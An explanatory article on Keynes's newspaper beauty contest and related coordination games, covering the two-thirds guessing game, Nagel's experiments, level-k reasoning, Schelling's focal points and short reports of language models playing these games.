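# Keynes's beauty contest: goals of matching and differing in game theory

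## What did Keynes's newspaper competition ask its players to do?

A Keynesian beauty contest is a game in which people win by choosing what the other players choose. It is named after the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who described such a game in 1936 to explain how professional investors pick shares. Economists have since based a family of games on his description. These games belong to game theory, the study of situations in which what each person gets depends on what several people do.

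In chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes compared professional investment to a kind of competition that newspapers ran. The paper printed a hundred photographs of faces, and each competitor picked the six prettiest. The prize went to the competitor "whose choice most nearly corresponds to the average preferences" of all the competitors. A competitor who sent in her own six favourites was therefore playing badly, unless her taste happened to match the average.

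Keynes counted the steps of reasoning as degrees. A competitor can pick the faces she finds prettiest, or those she thinks most people find prettiest. At what Keynes called the third degree, she guesses "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". He believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

These steps can lead to different answers. Suppose there are only two photographs, A and B, and a competitor, Ruth, likes A. She thinks the others privately like B, which is a reason to pick B. But she also thinks that each of them expects most people to like A and will send in A for that reason. At the third degree, Ruth therefore picks A because she expects the others to pick it, not because she likes it.

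Keynes's phrase "average preferences" is a little loose. If the newspaper counted whom people sincerely found prettiest, guessing those opinions, the second degree, would be enough to win. But the newspaper counts only the entries, and everyone fills in an entry with the prize in mind, so players have to guess about each other's guesses.

Competitions of roughly this sort did exist. The *Daily Mirror* ran a beauty contest in 1908 judged by a panel of experts, and readers began to vote too once papers could print photographs more easily, as the historian Rebecca Conway (2013) recounts. The film historian Chris O'Rourke, in *Imagining British Film Beauty*, quotes a 1920 letter from a manager at the film company Pathé to Lord Beaverbrook, owner of the *Express* newspapers, proposing a contest in which cinemagoers would vote on filmed contestants. One prize would go to the woman with the most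 votes, and another to whoever most accurately forecast the order of the voting. The contest went ahead, but O'Rourke reports no winner of the forecasting prize. Keynes named no newspaper, so he may have had some other competition in mind. Forecasting was also easier in Pathé's plan, where a forecaster needed only to know the public's taste, than in Keynes's version, where the forecasters are themselves the voters.

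### Why Keynes wrote it

Chapter 12 is about how people decide whether an investment is worth making. Keynes thought they had very little to go on, since nobody knows much about what a railway or a copper mine will earn in ten years' time. This mattered less when most owners ran their own businesses and could not easily get out. A stock exchange changes that by repricing businesses every day. Keynes compared the investor to a farmer who could look at the barometer after breakfast, take his capital out of farming, and think about putting it back later in the week. These prices also affect what gets built, since there is no sense in building a new enterprise for more than the price of a similar existing one.

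Keynes argued that expert investors mostly try to predict how the market will value a share in the near future, rather than correct the mistakes of amateurs. In his example, a share costs 25. An investor believes that its future earnings justify a price of 30, but she also believes that the market will value it at 20 in three months. Keynes said that it is not sensible to buy. If she sells in three months, she loses 5, a fifth of her money. Even an investor who means to keep the share for life does better to wait and pay 20, which leaves her 10 ahead by her own estimate instead of 5. What she should do today therefore depends on what other people will think in three months, even if her estimate of 30 is right.

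Keynes called this kind of forecasting *speculation*, and forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life *enterprise*. He did not claim that speculation always prevails. He granted that serious long-term investors exist and that it matters greatly to a market whether they predominate. But he thought their job was harder, because they need more skill and larger reserves and cannot safely borrow as much.

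Keynes described a second motive for following the crowd, which is that investors want to protect their reputations. Committees and boards manage much of the money that goes into shares, and a long-term investor looks eccentric to them. If his unusual choice succeeds, they conclude that he was rash and lucky, and if it fails, they show him little mercy. Keynes's summary was that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This motive does not depend on the share price, so a fund manager who is certain that the crowd is wrong and that the price will soon correct might still hold what everyone else holds, because the people who judge him compare him with everyone else. The economist John Kay generalizes the point in *Beauty in markets is best judged by the beholder*, arguing that there is pressure to conform wherever someone measures performance against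 a comparison group.

Readers of Keynes disagree about whether his investors are being foolish. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler, in an essay for Chicago Booth, *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'* (2015), treats him as a forerunner of behavioural finance, which studies how psychology moves markets. According to *In the Long Run We Are All Herd* (2020), psychology matters little here, and the contest grows out of the way capitalism has developed. Keynes's text offers support for both readings. He wrote of mass psychology and ignorant individuals, but he also wrote that the professionals' behaviour follows inevitably from the way the market is organised, not from any "wrong-headed propensity". For the contest itself, the structural reading seems stronger. Keynes even considered making the purchase of a share as permanent as marriage, because an investor who could never sell would have to think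 only about long-term prospects. (He drew back because people who could not sell might not buy.) The proposal makes sense only if investors care about one another's opinions because of the market's rules, and not because of some weakness of character.

### A version with three competitors

Keynes never turned the competition into a formal model, as *Keynes' Metaphor of the Newspaper Competition* points out. A small version is enough to introduce game theorists' terms. It is adapted from a voting contest that is the main example in *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015).

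Ruth, Sam and Tess are the *players*. Each makes one *choice*, photograph A or photograph B, without seeing what the others choose. A *profile* lists every player's choice in the order Ruth, Sam, Tess, so in the profile AAB, Ruth and Sam chose A and Tess chose B. The *result* is the photograph with more votes. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well a player does in a given profile. In this game, a player gets 1 for choosing the winning photograph and 0 otherwise.

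A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff she can get, given what the others have chosen. If Sam and Tess both choose A, Ruth's best response is A. If they split, Ruth's vote decides the result, so she wins either way and both choices are best responses. Game theorists call a player *pivotal* when she can change the result by changing her own choice.

A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a profile in which every player is playing a best response to the others. This means that no player can do better by changing only his or her own choice. The eight profiles are easy to check one by one.

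| Profile | Result | Payoffs (Ruth, Sam, Tess) | Who would gain by switching alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | 1, 1, 1 | nobody |
| AAB | A | 1, 1, 0 | Tess |
| ABA | A | 1, 0, 1 | Sam |
| BAA | A | 0, 1, 1 | Ruth |
| ABB | B | 0, 1, 1 | Ruth |
| BAB | B | 1, 0, 1 | Sam |
| BBA | B | 1, 1, 0 | Tess |
| BBB | B | 1, 1, 1 | nobody |

The equilibria are AAA and BBB, regardless of which face the players find prettier. Even if all three find A much prettier, BBB is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to A alone loses and gets nothing.

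The same is true of the full competition. There are 1,192,052,400 ways to pick six photographs from a hundred. Each is an equilibrium if every competitor sends it in, because anyone who then changed her entry would move away from the average and lose her chance of the prize.

Paying players more for agreeing on a better face still leaves more than one equilibrium. Mauersberger, Nagel and Bühren (2019), in *Bounded rationality in Keynesian beauty contests*, imagine an experimenter who ranks the faces and pays the winners more when they have agreed on a higher-ranked one. If agreeing on A pays 2 and agreeing on B pays 1, all three players prefer AAA to BBB. But a player who switches alone from BBB goes from 1 to 0, so BBB is still an equilibrium. Mauersberger and colleagues add that it is not clear whether everyone would pick the top face, and that economists regard having so many equilibria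 as a serious difficulty. Equilibrium identifies the profiles from which no player would gain by switching alone. It doesn't help Ruth work out which of them the others will choose, which was the task Keynes set his competitors.

In the small version, unlike in Keynes's market, everybody can win at once. The economists Alessandro Lanteri and Anna Carabelli (2008), in *Beauty Contested*, stress that Keynes had in mind a situation where not everyone can win, and where investors try "to outwit the crowd". Splitting a single prize among the winners does not capture this. In AAA each player would get a third, a player who switched would get nothing, and the equilibria would be the same as before. The small version leaves out timing. Keynes also likened investment to Snap and Musical Chairs, games in which players must move at the right moment. A speculator wants to own what the crowd will want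 in three months before the crowd does, so she tries to match other people's later choices while staying ahead of their present ones.

### Three kinds of goal

The payoffs above are based on Tess wanting to have chosen the winner, but she could have other goals with the same photographs and majority rule.

A player might have an *outcome goal* and want a particular result whatever she herself chose. For example, she might want photograph A to win because it shows her sister. She might have a *coordination goal* and want her choice to match the choices of others or the winning choice. Or she might have a *differentiation goal* and want her choice to differ from the choices of others or from the winning choice, like a party guest who hopes that nobody else is wearing the same dress.

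The profile AAB, in which A wins and Tess chooses B, distinguishes three goals she might have. If she wants A to win, she is perfectly happy. If she wants to match the winner, she is unhappy and would rather have chosen A. If she wants to differ from the winner, she is happy because she chose differently, not because A won.

If Tess had chosen A instead, making the profile AAA, the result would be the same. A player with an outcome goal therefore has no reason to prefer either profile, while a player with a coordination goal strictly prefers AAA and a player with a differentiation goal strictly prefers AAB. This is why Hedges and colleagues remark that knowing whether A or B wins is not enough to describe a judge who only wants to have voted for the winner, because that also depends on who chose what. In *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (2016), players who want to coordinate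 or differentiate look to the other player's action, not to a specific outcome.

Coordination goals come in two sorts. Keynes's competitors match to win a prize, and without it they would have no reason to care what anyone else picked. Their matching is *instrumental*, a means to something else, as is the matching of a fund manager who follows the crowd to keep his job. Matching is *intrinsic* for people who do it because they like matching or dislike standing alone. Kay's examples of conformity include wearing the clothes and enjoying the music that people of one's own age like, and he remarks that "the crowd is where your friends are". These examples could be either sort. A teenager may wear the right shoes to keep her friends, or because it feels good to be dressed like them.

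A table of payoffs cannot distinguish players who match others to win a prize from players who enjoy matching, because the number 1 can stand for either the cash or the warm feeling. A single choice cannot distinguish them either, since both kinds of player pick the popular face. One can find out by removing the prize and seeing whether the matching stops.

### One name for several games

The phrase "beauty contest" now refers to at least three games. One is the matching game above, which is closest to what Keynes described. In another, which is what many economists mean by the phrase, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess nearest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

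Keynes's contest and the number game call for similar reasoning, because players in both have to think about what others think that others think. Thaler calls the two formally identical for this reason, but their equilibria differ. In Keynes's contest, it is an equilibrium for everyone to pick the same face, whichever face that is. In the number game, as Mauersberger and colleagues explain, the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero. Lanteri and Carabelli also see important differences, and in the 2011 version of their article they sort beauty contests into several types.

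In the remaining game, a player tries both to be right about some unknown fact and to be close to what the others choose. *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (2019) divides the payoff into a "guessing component" and a "coordination component". This differs from the newspaper competition, where no fact about beauty could win anyone the prize, but it is closer to the stock market that Keynes was trying to explain. The share in his example would earn something over the years, and the investor who valued it at 30 could be right or wrong about that.

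## What happens when people guess two-thirds of the average?

Economists also call the two-thirds number game the *guessing game*. In its general form, players guess numbers from 0 to 100, and the organiser multiplies the average by a fraction, *p*, that everyone knows in advance. The player whose guess is nearest to the result, called the *target*, wins a fixed prize, and tied players share it. If *p* is 2/3 and Ruth, Sam and Tess guess 20, 40 and 60, the average is 40 and the target is 26.7, so Ruth wins.

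A French puzzle magazine, *Jeux & Stratégie*, seems to have run the game first, in 1981, to break a tie. Almost 15,000 readers had entered a competition, and 4,078 of them had tied for first place. The chief editor, Alain Ledoux, sent these readers a letter with new puzzles. The last one asked for a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average would win. The economist Alvin Roth (2009) reports in *Nagel's guessing/beauty contest game* that the average was 134,822,738.26. That is 13.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, much lower than the usual average for first-time players, but Ledoux's readers had all just solved a round of puzzles and knew that the others had too.

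Economists did not learn the game from Ledoux. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* (Bühren, Frank and Nagel, 2012) describes how they rediscovered him only when he entered an online version for chess players almost thirty years later. The economist Hervé Moulin had put the game in a 1986 textbook as an example of how to work out which choices a rational player could justify, and *Inspired and inspiring* (Nagel, Bühren and Frank, 2016) places him at the centre of the game's discovery. Rosemarie Nagel met the game in a class where the lecturer, Roger Guesnerie, used it as a demonstration. She turned it into a laboratory experiment, reported in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995).

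### Two ways of reaching zero

Everyone guessing zero is the only equilibrium for any p below 1, including 2/3. If anyone guesses above zero, the highest guess is above the target, because the target is only a fraction of the average, and the player who made that guess would improve her chances by guessing lower. For example, if Ruth, Sam and Tess all guess 30, the target is 20, and Tess could win the whole prize instead of a third of it by dropping to 29.

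A player can reach zero by ruling out guesses. Even if everybody guessed 100, the target would be only 66.7, so a guess above 66.7 can never do better than 66.7. Game theorists call such a guess *dominated*, meaning that some other guess does at least as well whatever the others do, and sometimes does better. If Ruth believes that the others are rational, she expects none of them to guess above 66.7, so the target cannot be above 44.4. If she also believes that they believe this about one another, the limit falls to 29.6, and further steps of the same reasoning lower it towards zero. This procedure is called *iterated elimination of dominated strategies*.

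A player can also start from what an unthinking person might do. Someone who picks at random between 0 and 100 picks 50 on average, so if Ruth expects others to do that, her best guess is 33.3. If she expects everyone else to guess 33.3, her best guess is 22.2. Economists call someone who reasons this way a *level-k player*, where k is the number of steps. Level-0 players do not think about the others at all, level-1 players make their best guess assuming everyone else is level-0, level-2 players assume everyone else is level-1, and so on.

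| Steps | Highest guess left after elimination (100 × (2/3)^k) | Guess of a level-k player (50 × (2/3)^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 |

(The level-k numbers are very slightly too high, because a player's own guess also pulls the average down. In a group of sixteen, the best reply to fifteen people who average 50 is 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects tried to correct for this.)

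The numbers in both columns shrink by a third at each step, but the elimination numbers are only upper limits. A player who has ruled out everything above 44.4 could still guess 40, 20 or 0. A level-k number is a specific guess, and it is the right one if everybody else stops exactly one step earlier.

The arguments also rest on different assumptions. Elimination uses only the rules of the game and *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Level-k reasoning needs a belief about what an unthinking player does. Under level-k reasoning, a perfectly rational player can stop at 22.2 if she has good reason to think the others will stop at 33.3.

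### Larger fractions, whole numbers and two players

When p is above 1, players can't rule out any guess, since the target could be 100 or higher. With p = 4/3, it is an equilibrium for everyone to guess 100, because the target is then 133 and 100 is the closest allowed guess. In a group of three or more, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to guess zero. If one of three players moves up to 30, the average is 10 and the target is 13.3, which is closer to 0 than to 30, so she loses. There are no other equilibria. Elimination doesn't help a player choose here, but a level-k player still guesses 66.7 at level 1, 88.9 at level 2, and 100 at every higher level.

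Restricting players to whole numbers adds equilibria. When the target is two-thirds of the average (p = 2/3) and the group is fairly large, everyone can guess 1, because the target is then about 0.67, which is closer to 1 than to 0. The number of equilibria grows as p approaches 1. With p = 0.9, everyone could settle on any one of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999, *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*).

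With two players and p below 1, neither player needs to predict the other's guess. The average is the midpoint of the two guesses and the target is below it, so the lower guess always wins. If p is two-thirds and Ruth guesses 0 while Sam guesses 50, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is 16.7 away from Ruth's guess and 33.3 away from Sam's. Guessing 0 is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning that it never does worse than another guess and sometimes does better.

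### Nagel's experiment

Nagel ran ten sessions with 166 people in all. She used p = 1/2 in three sessions, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in three. Each session had 15 to 18 people, who sat far apart in a large classroom and played four rounds together. After each round they saw all the guesses, the average and the target on the blackboard, without names. The winner of each round got 20 Deutschmarks, about $13, and everyone got 5 Deutschmarks for turning up.

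An experimenter can't tell the two kinds of reasoning apart with p = 1/2, because 50, 25 and 12.5 are steps in both. The steps differ with p = 2/3, and elimination has no steps with p = 4/3.

| | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 48 | 67 | 51 |
| Average guess, round 1 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 60.1 |
| Best guess given that average | about 13.5 | about 25 | about 80 |
| Median guess, round 1 | 17 | 28 to 35, by session | 66 |
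| Median guess, round 4 | 0.3 to 2, by session | 3 to 10, by session | 100 |

In the first round, none of the 115 players with p below 1 guessed the equilibrium number, zero, and only 6 percent guessed below 10. With p = 1/2 and with p = 2/3, almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, few were in between, and only 6 to 10 percent were at level 3 or beyond. When Nagel tried 100 as the starting point for the p = 2/3 sessions, the steps fitted less well, and she concluded that most players had not started there. The median guess of 66 with p = 4/3 also fits a starting point of 50, which gives a level-1 number of 66.7.

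Players who stopped after two steps of reasoning came close to the best guess, while anyone who worked out the equilibrium and played it would have lost. When the target was two-thirds of the average, the best guess was about 25, close to the level-2 number of 22.2, and roughly a quarter of players guessed near there. When the target was half the average, the best guess was about 13.5, and nearly 30 percent of players guessed near the level-2 number of 12.5.

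In later rounds the guesses moved towards an equilibrium. When p was 4/3, 100 was already the best guess in round 2, and 68 percent of players chose it in round 4. Some of the others said they were trying to bring the average back down, or that a share of a split prize was too small to make them choose the obvious answer. When p was 1/2, more than half of the guesses in round 4 were below 1, although only three of the 48 players chose 0. When p was 2/3, guesses fell more slowly, and only one player guessed below 1.

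As the guesses fell, players kept thinking about as far ahead as before, but from a lower starting point. Nagel found little support for the idea that they were learning to reason more deeply. She counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50. In one of the p = 2/3 sessions, the averages in the first three rounds were 37.7, 20.2 and 10.0. Two steps down from each of these gives 16.8, 9.0 and 4.4, and the medians in the rounds that followed were 17, 9 and 3. Other sessions fit less neatly, but two steps was the most common depth in most sessions, in every round.

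Nagel proposed a simpler account of how players adjusted their guesses. Each player guesses some fraction of the last round's average. If her fraction was too high to win, she chooses a smaller one next time, and if it was too low, she chooses a larger one. Among players who had not just won, about 73 percent of the changes went in the predicted direction.

### Newspaper readers and chess players

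Results from students with a few minutes to think in a classroom might not apply to other people. In 1997 three publications ran the game for their readers with p = 2/3 and much bigger prizes. Thaler ran it in the *Financial Times*, Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Nagel in the Spanish business daily *Expansión*, and Reinhard Selten and Nagel in the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Nagel and Bosch-Domènech's paper compares the three. In 2009 the economists Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank invited readers of ChessBase, a chess news site, to play online. *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* (2009) reports the results.

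| Contest | Entries | Average | Winning guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 1,476 | 18.9 | 13 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | 25.5 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| ChessBase | over 6,000 | 32.2 | 21.473 |

Newspaper experiments are hard to control. The *Financial Times*'s lawyer insisted on whole numbers because he thought a game with decimals would be pure luck and therefore illegal gambling. The paper also printed an example in which 20 won, which may be why it received fewer guesses above 50 than the other newspapers. One *Expansión* reader asked friends by email to enter 100, so that he could win with a higher number than anyone else would think of.

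Even so, the three newspaper contests produced similar patterns. The most popular guesses were around 33, around 22, and the equilibrium number, with no other notable peak between 22 and the equilibrium. Nagel and colleagues found no comment from a reader who had stopped after exactly four steps. People who had gone two or three steps tended to see that the process never stops.

Nagel and colleagues then pooled these contests with fourteen smaller experiments and estimated what share of each group reasoned at each level. Their statistical model treats the guesses as a mixture of clusters, one for each level, plus some guesses that could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

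| Group | Anywhere (level 0) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory (86) | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Students with a week to think (119) | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Newspaper readers (7,889) | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Economists and students of game theory (146) | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

The model estimated the centres of the first three clusters from the data rather than fixing them in advance. For newspaper readers they were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the level-k numbers of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. This is fairly strong support for level-k as a summary of where guesses fall. The share of players in each cluster is much less stable and depends on who is playing and how long they have, so no single figure describes how deeply people reason.

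Chess grandmasters did not all choose the equilibrium in the guessing game, although all those who took part in an experiment on a different game had chosen an equilibrium that ordinary players rarely reach. The 28 grandmasters guessed 33.0 on average, slightly higher than everyone else. Across the whole sample, players with a chess rating 200 points higher guessed about one lower, an effect that Bühren and Frank called minuscule and preliminary. They also considered whether strong players might see the equilibrium but choose another number because they are better at predicting other people's guesses. If so, strong players' guesses should have been closer to the target, but they were only very slightly closer.

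In a second round, each player faced only opponents in the same rating group. Bühren and Frank (2010) report in *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares* that grandmasters still behaved much like other people, so skill at chess does not seem to carry over to the guessing game.

### Limited reasoning, or beliefs about other people?

A maths class in Göttingen decided to enter the *Spektrum* contest together. One pupil, Ulfert, pointed out that no number above 66 2/3 could win. Another, Helena, suggested taking two-thirds of 33 1/3 and then two-thirds of that. Ulfert objected that one could go on multiplying, and the class saw that the numbers kept getting smaller. Then they argued about how many other readers would notice this. Johanna thought the magazine's readers were quite sophisticated. The class sent in 0.0228623, but the winning guess was 14.7.

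The pupils reasoned well but lost because they misjudged what other people would guess. A guess of 22 may therefore come from someone who stopped after two steps, or from someone who reasoned all the way to zero but expected that others would not.

The *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced in 2004, makes this ambiguity precise. A level-k player believes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than she does, which is an implausible belief for a deep thinker. In a cognitive hierarchy, as *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) describes it, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in proportion to how common they are in the population. She is still overconfident, because she assumes that nobody else thinks as deeply as she does.

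Suppose that the number of steps people take averages 1.5 and follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. Then there are three level-1 players for every two level-0 players. A level-1 player guesses 33.3, as before. A level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to average 50 and 60 percent to guess 33.3, for an overall average of 40, so she guesses 26.7, not 22.2. Level-3 and level-4 players guess 23.9 and 22.8. The more deeply players think, the closer the mixture they expect is to the real one, whose average is about 33.5, so their guesses never fall below about 22.3.

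So the guesses alone cannot settle the matter, but players' comments offer more evidence. Nagel and colleagues randomly selected 50 *Spektrum* readers whose comments described the whole chain of steps down to zero. Twenty-one of them guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 knew the equilibrium but chose to guess higher. Nineteen of those 29 still guessed below 10, well under the winning guess, so their beliefs about other readers were not very accurate. People who see the equilibrium seem to overestimate how many others do.

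Readers who first tried the contest on other people did better. Twenty-one of the *Spektrum* entrants said they had done this, with friends, relatives or a school class. Half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all the entrants. The winning numbers of all three newspapers fell in that range. One of the twenty-one tried the game on 150 people over the internet, found a winning number of 14.81, and sent in 14.2, which came very close to winning.

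People also change their guesses when their opponents change. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had people play for a £3 prize in groups of three, against other people and against language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The same people guessed significantly lower against the models. Their ability to reason can't have changed much between tasks, so some of them must have guessed higher against humans because of what they expected humans to do.

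Players' beliefs about each other cannot explain every guess. When p is 2/3, no such belief justifies guessing above 67, but one in ten of Nagel's players did so in the first round. The two-player game is a cleaner test because zero is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In a study Brit Grosskopf and Nagel published in 2008, a large majority of players in this game still did not choose zero. *Inspired and inspiring* adds a two-player version with two ways of paying the players. These give the game different theoretical properties, but neither newcomers nor experts in game theory noticed the difference.

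The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which players explain their guesses. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), each player suggests a guess to a team-mate and gives reasons, which the researchers then read. Only three players identified the equilibrium and eight used iterated elimination, compared with two for each in an earlier study that used the same method. The messages also cast some doubt on the assumption that everybody starts from 50. Of the 35 players who gave a view about the average guess of unthinking players, 13 put it at exactly 50, compared with 21 of 36 in the earlier study.

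Limited reasoning is probably the better explanation for most first-time players, who guess in the 20s or 30s because they have taken one or two steps of reasoning and have not thought of zero. Beliefs about other players matter more among people who have seen the equilibrium, and their common mistake is to guess too low.

### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to test whether language models could stand in for people in such experiments, and so far the models' guesses seem to differ from people's. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave the two-thirds game to six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, with 30 copies of a model in each run. People's guesses spread over several levels, but each model put nearly all its guesses at one or two points. The largest guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting, which is a step of elimination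 and not a level-k number. Up to the second-largest size, bigger models mostly guessed lower. Teo also cites a 2025 experiment in which more capable models guessed about 18 where people had guessed about 37. A guess of 18 would have been too low against Nagel's students. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, had four Qwen 2.5 models play five rounds with p = 1/2 and a range of 0 to 200. The two larger models lowered their guesses from round to round much as people do, while the two smaller ones hardly moved. The smallest often guessed above the average it had predicted, although the target was half of that average.

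A low guess from a language model is hard to interpret because the game and its solution appear often in training text. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) wrote new or altered games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models stayed accurate through ten levels, whereas people in comparable experiments reach about four at most. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, their accuracy dropped sharply. They took the wrong number of steps rather than miscalculating a best response. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a budget among several contests. People beat the language models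 because they judged better how deeply their opponents would think. In the guessing game, people usually find it harder to see the steps at all than to judge how many steps others will take.

### What the fraction does to the goal

Nagel pointed out that Keynes's own contest corresponds to p = 1, which gives players a plain coordination goal. An experimenter who ran that game would learn nothing about depth of reasoning, because if level-0 players average 50, players at every higher level also guess 50. With p = 2/3, each level guesses a different number, so the experimenter can infer depth from the guesses.

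Setting p = 2/3 also changes what the players want. Tess now wants to be a third below the average instead of at it, which is 40 if the average is 60 and 20 if it is 30. The players can't all be below their own average, so they can all be satisfied only at zero, where a third of the average is also zero. This is why the game has one equilibrium instead of one for every number.

Tess's best guess rises when the others guess higher and falls when they guess lower, so her new goal is not a differentiation goal, even though she wants to be away from the average. Economists call choices that behave like this *strategic complements*. In some other guessing games, players want to go down when the others go up, and people behave quite differently. Tess wants to follow the crowd while staying a little ahead of it, much as Keynes's speculator does. Roth sees the same thing in job markets, where each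 employer tries to recruit slightly earlier than its rivals and they all end up hiring much too early.

The new goal also removes a central problem of Keynes's contest, how players settle on one of several options. With p = 2/3, the game has only one equilibrium, and perfectly rational players who knew one another to be rational would all choose it.

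## How do people match when matching is all that pays?

When p = 1 in the guessing game, that problem returns, because the players can all settle on the same number, whatever it is, just as Keynes's competitors could settle on any photographs.

Suppose Ruth picks photograph A because she expects Sam to pick A, and she expects this because she thinks he expects A from her. Her reasoning is sound, but she could justify picking B in the same way. She can work out her best response once she has a belief about Sam's choice, but that belief has to come from somewhere else. Two people choosing at random from a hundred photographs would match once in a hundred tries on average, but real people match much more often.

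### Schelling's questions

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people match by looking for an option that stands out and that each expects the other to notice. Economists call such an option a *focal point*. Schelling demonstrated the idea with an informal survey in which people tried to give the same answer as a partner they could not talk to.

In Schelling's best-known question, two people have to meet in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. The most common answer was noon, at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The terminal is no better a meeting place than a library or a bar, but many of his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from New Haven arrive there, so people from another town might have picked somewhere else.

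When Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, 36 of 42 said heads. When he asked them to circle one of the numbers 7, 100, 13, 261, 99 and 555, 37 of 41 circled one of the first three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100. Each of those three stands out for a different reason. 7 comes first and many people think it lucky, 100 is the only round number, and 13 is famously unlucky. An option is most useful as a focal point when no other option stands out.

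### Picking and matching

Schelling's survey didn't show whether people were trying to match or just writing down the first thing that came to mind. Most people might say "heads" even if they weren't trying to match. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated the two by giving the same questions to two groups of students. One group of 88 could give any answer they liked, while the other group of 90 earned money by giving the same answer as an unknown partner.

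| Question | Most common answer when picking freely | Most common answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| A date | 25 December (6%) | 25 December (44%) |
| A boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| A flower | rose (35%) | rose (67%) |
| A number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| A colour | blue (39%) | red (59%) |
| Heads or tails | heads (76%) | heads (87%) |

Trying to match makes the most difference when there are many possible answers. Two people naming a year had less than an 8 percent chance of matching when they picked freely, but at least a 37 percent chance when they tried to match, since that was the chance that both would say 1990. With heads or tails, the chance rose only from 64 to 77 percent, because most people said heads even when picking freely.

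For the date, the name, the flower and the coin, people trying to match gathered on the answer that was already the most popular, as one would expect if they asked themselves what other people like or think of first. For the year, the number and the colour, the most popular answer changed. Many of those who picked freely may have named 1971 because they were born around then. Those trying to match favoured 1990, which seems to have been the year in which they were playing and so was the same for everybody. They also favoured the number 1, which is hardly anyone's favourite but is where counting starts.

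Mehta and colleagues distinguished three kinds of *salience*, the quality of standing out. An option has *primary salience* for people if it comes to their minds when they have no reason to think about anyone else. It has *secondary salience* if they expect it to come to other people's minds. It has *Schelling salience* if it is the one chosen by a rule that would lead people to match if they all followed it. For example, people asked to name a year would match if they all named the current year, but generally not if they all named the year they were born.

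### A kitten, a loris and a polar bear

In December 2010 Planet Money, an economics programme on the American broadcaster NPR, tried Keynes's contest on its audience. About 12,000 people watched three short videos, of a kitten, a slow loris and a baby polar bear. According to NPR's *Our Cute Animal Experiment Explained* (2011), the website randomly assigned people to one of two groups. One group chose the animal they found cutest, while the other chose the animal they thought other participants were most likely to vote cutest.

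| | Own favourite | Expected favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Kitten | 50% | 75.7% (4,517 votes) |
| Slow loris | 27% | 14.7% (879 votes) |
| Baby polar bear | 23% | 9.6% (573 votes) |

The vote counts come from NPR's *Ranking Cute Animals* (2011), and the shares for the first group come from the economics blog Twenty Cent Paradigms (2011).

Because the assignment was random, about half of the second group must also have liked the loris or the bear best, but only a quarter voted for either. At least half of the people who preferred another animal therefore voted for the kitten. One of them was Marla Wood, a listener from Colorado, who told NPR that she found the loris cutest but expected everybody else to choose the cat. The chance that two people from the same group would give the same answer was 38 percent in the first group and 60 percent in the second.

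The participants were volunteers, and many were already interested in economics. In *Planet Money on Kittens, Keynes, and the Stock Market* (2011), for example, the law professor Thomas Lambert recounts coming to the experiment through an economics blog. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, but other audiences might have liked the animals in different proportions. NPR's reports also mention no prize, so people had little reason to think hard.

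A more serious limit is that the second group answered an easier question than Keynes's. They were asked which animal people would vote cutest, which is only Keynes's second degree of reasoning. The kitten was also the true favourite, so anyone who thought carefully at any degree would have chosen it. NPR concluded that a market full of people like Marla could produce a huge kitten bubble even if nobody thought kittens were cute. That could happen in principle, since any common choice is an equilibrium, but the vote is evidence only that guessing about others makes a real favourite look more popular than it is.

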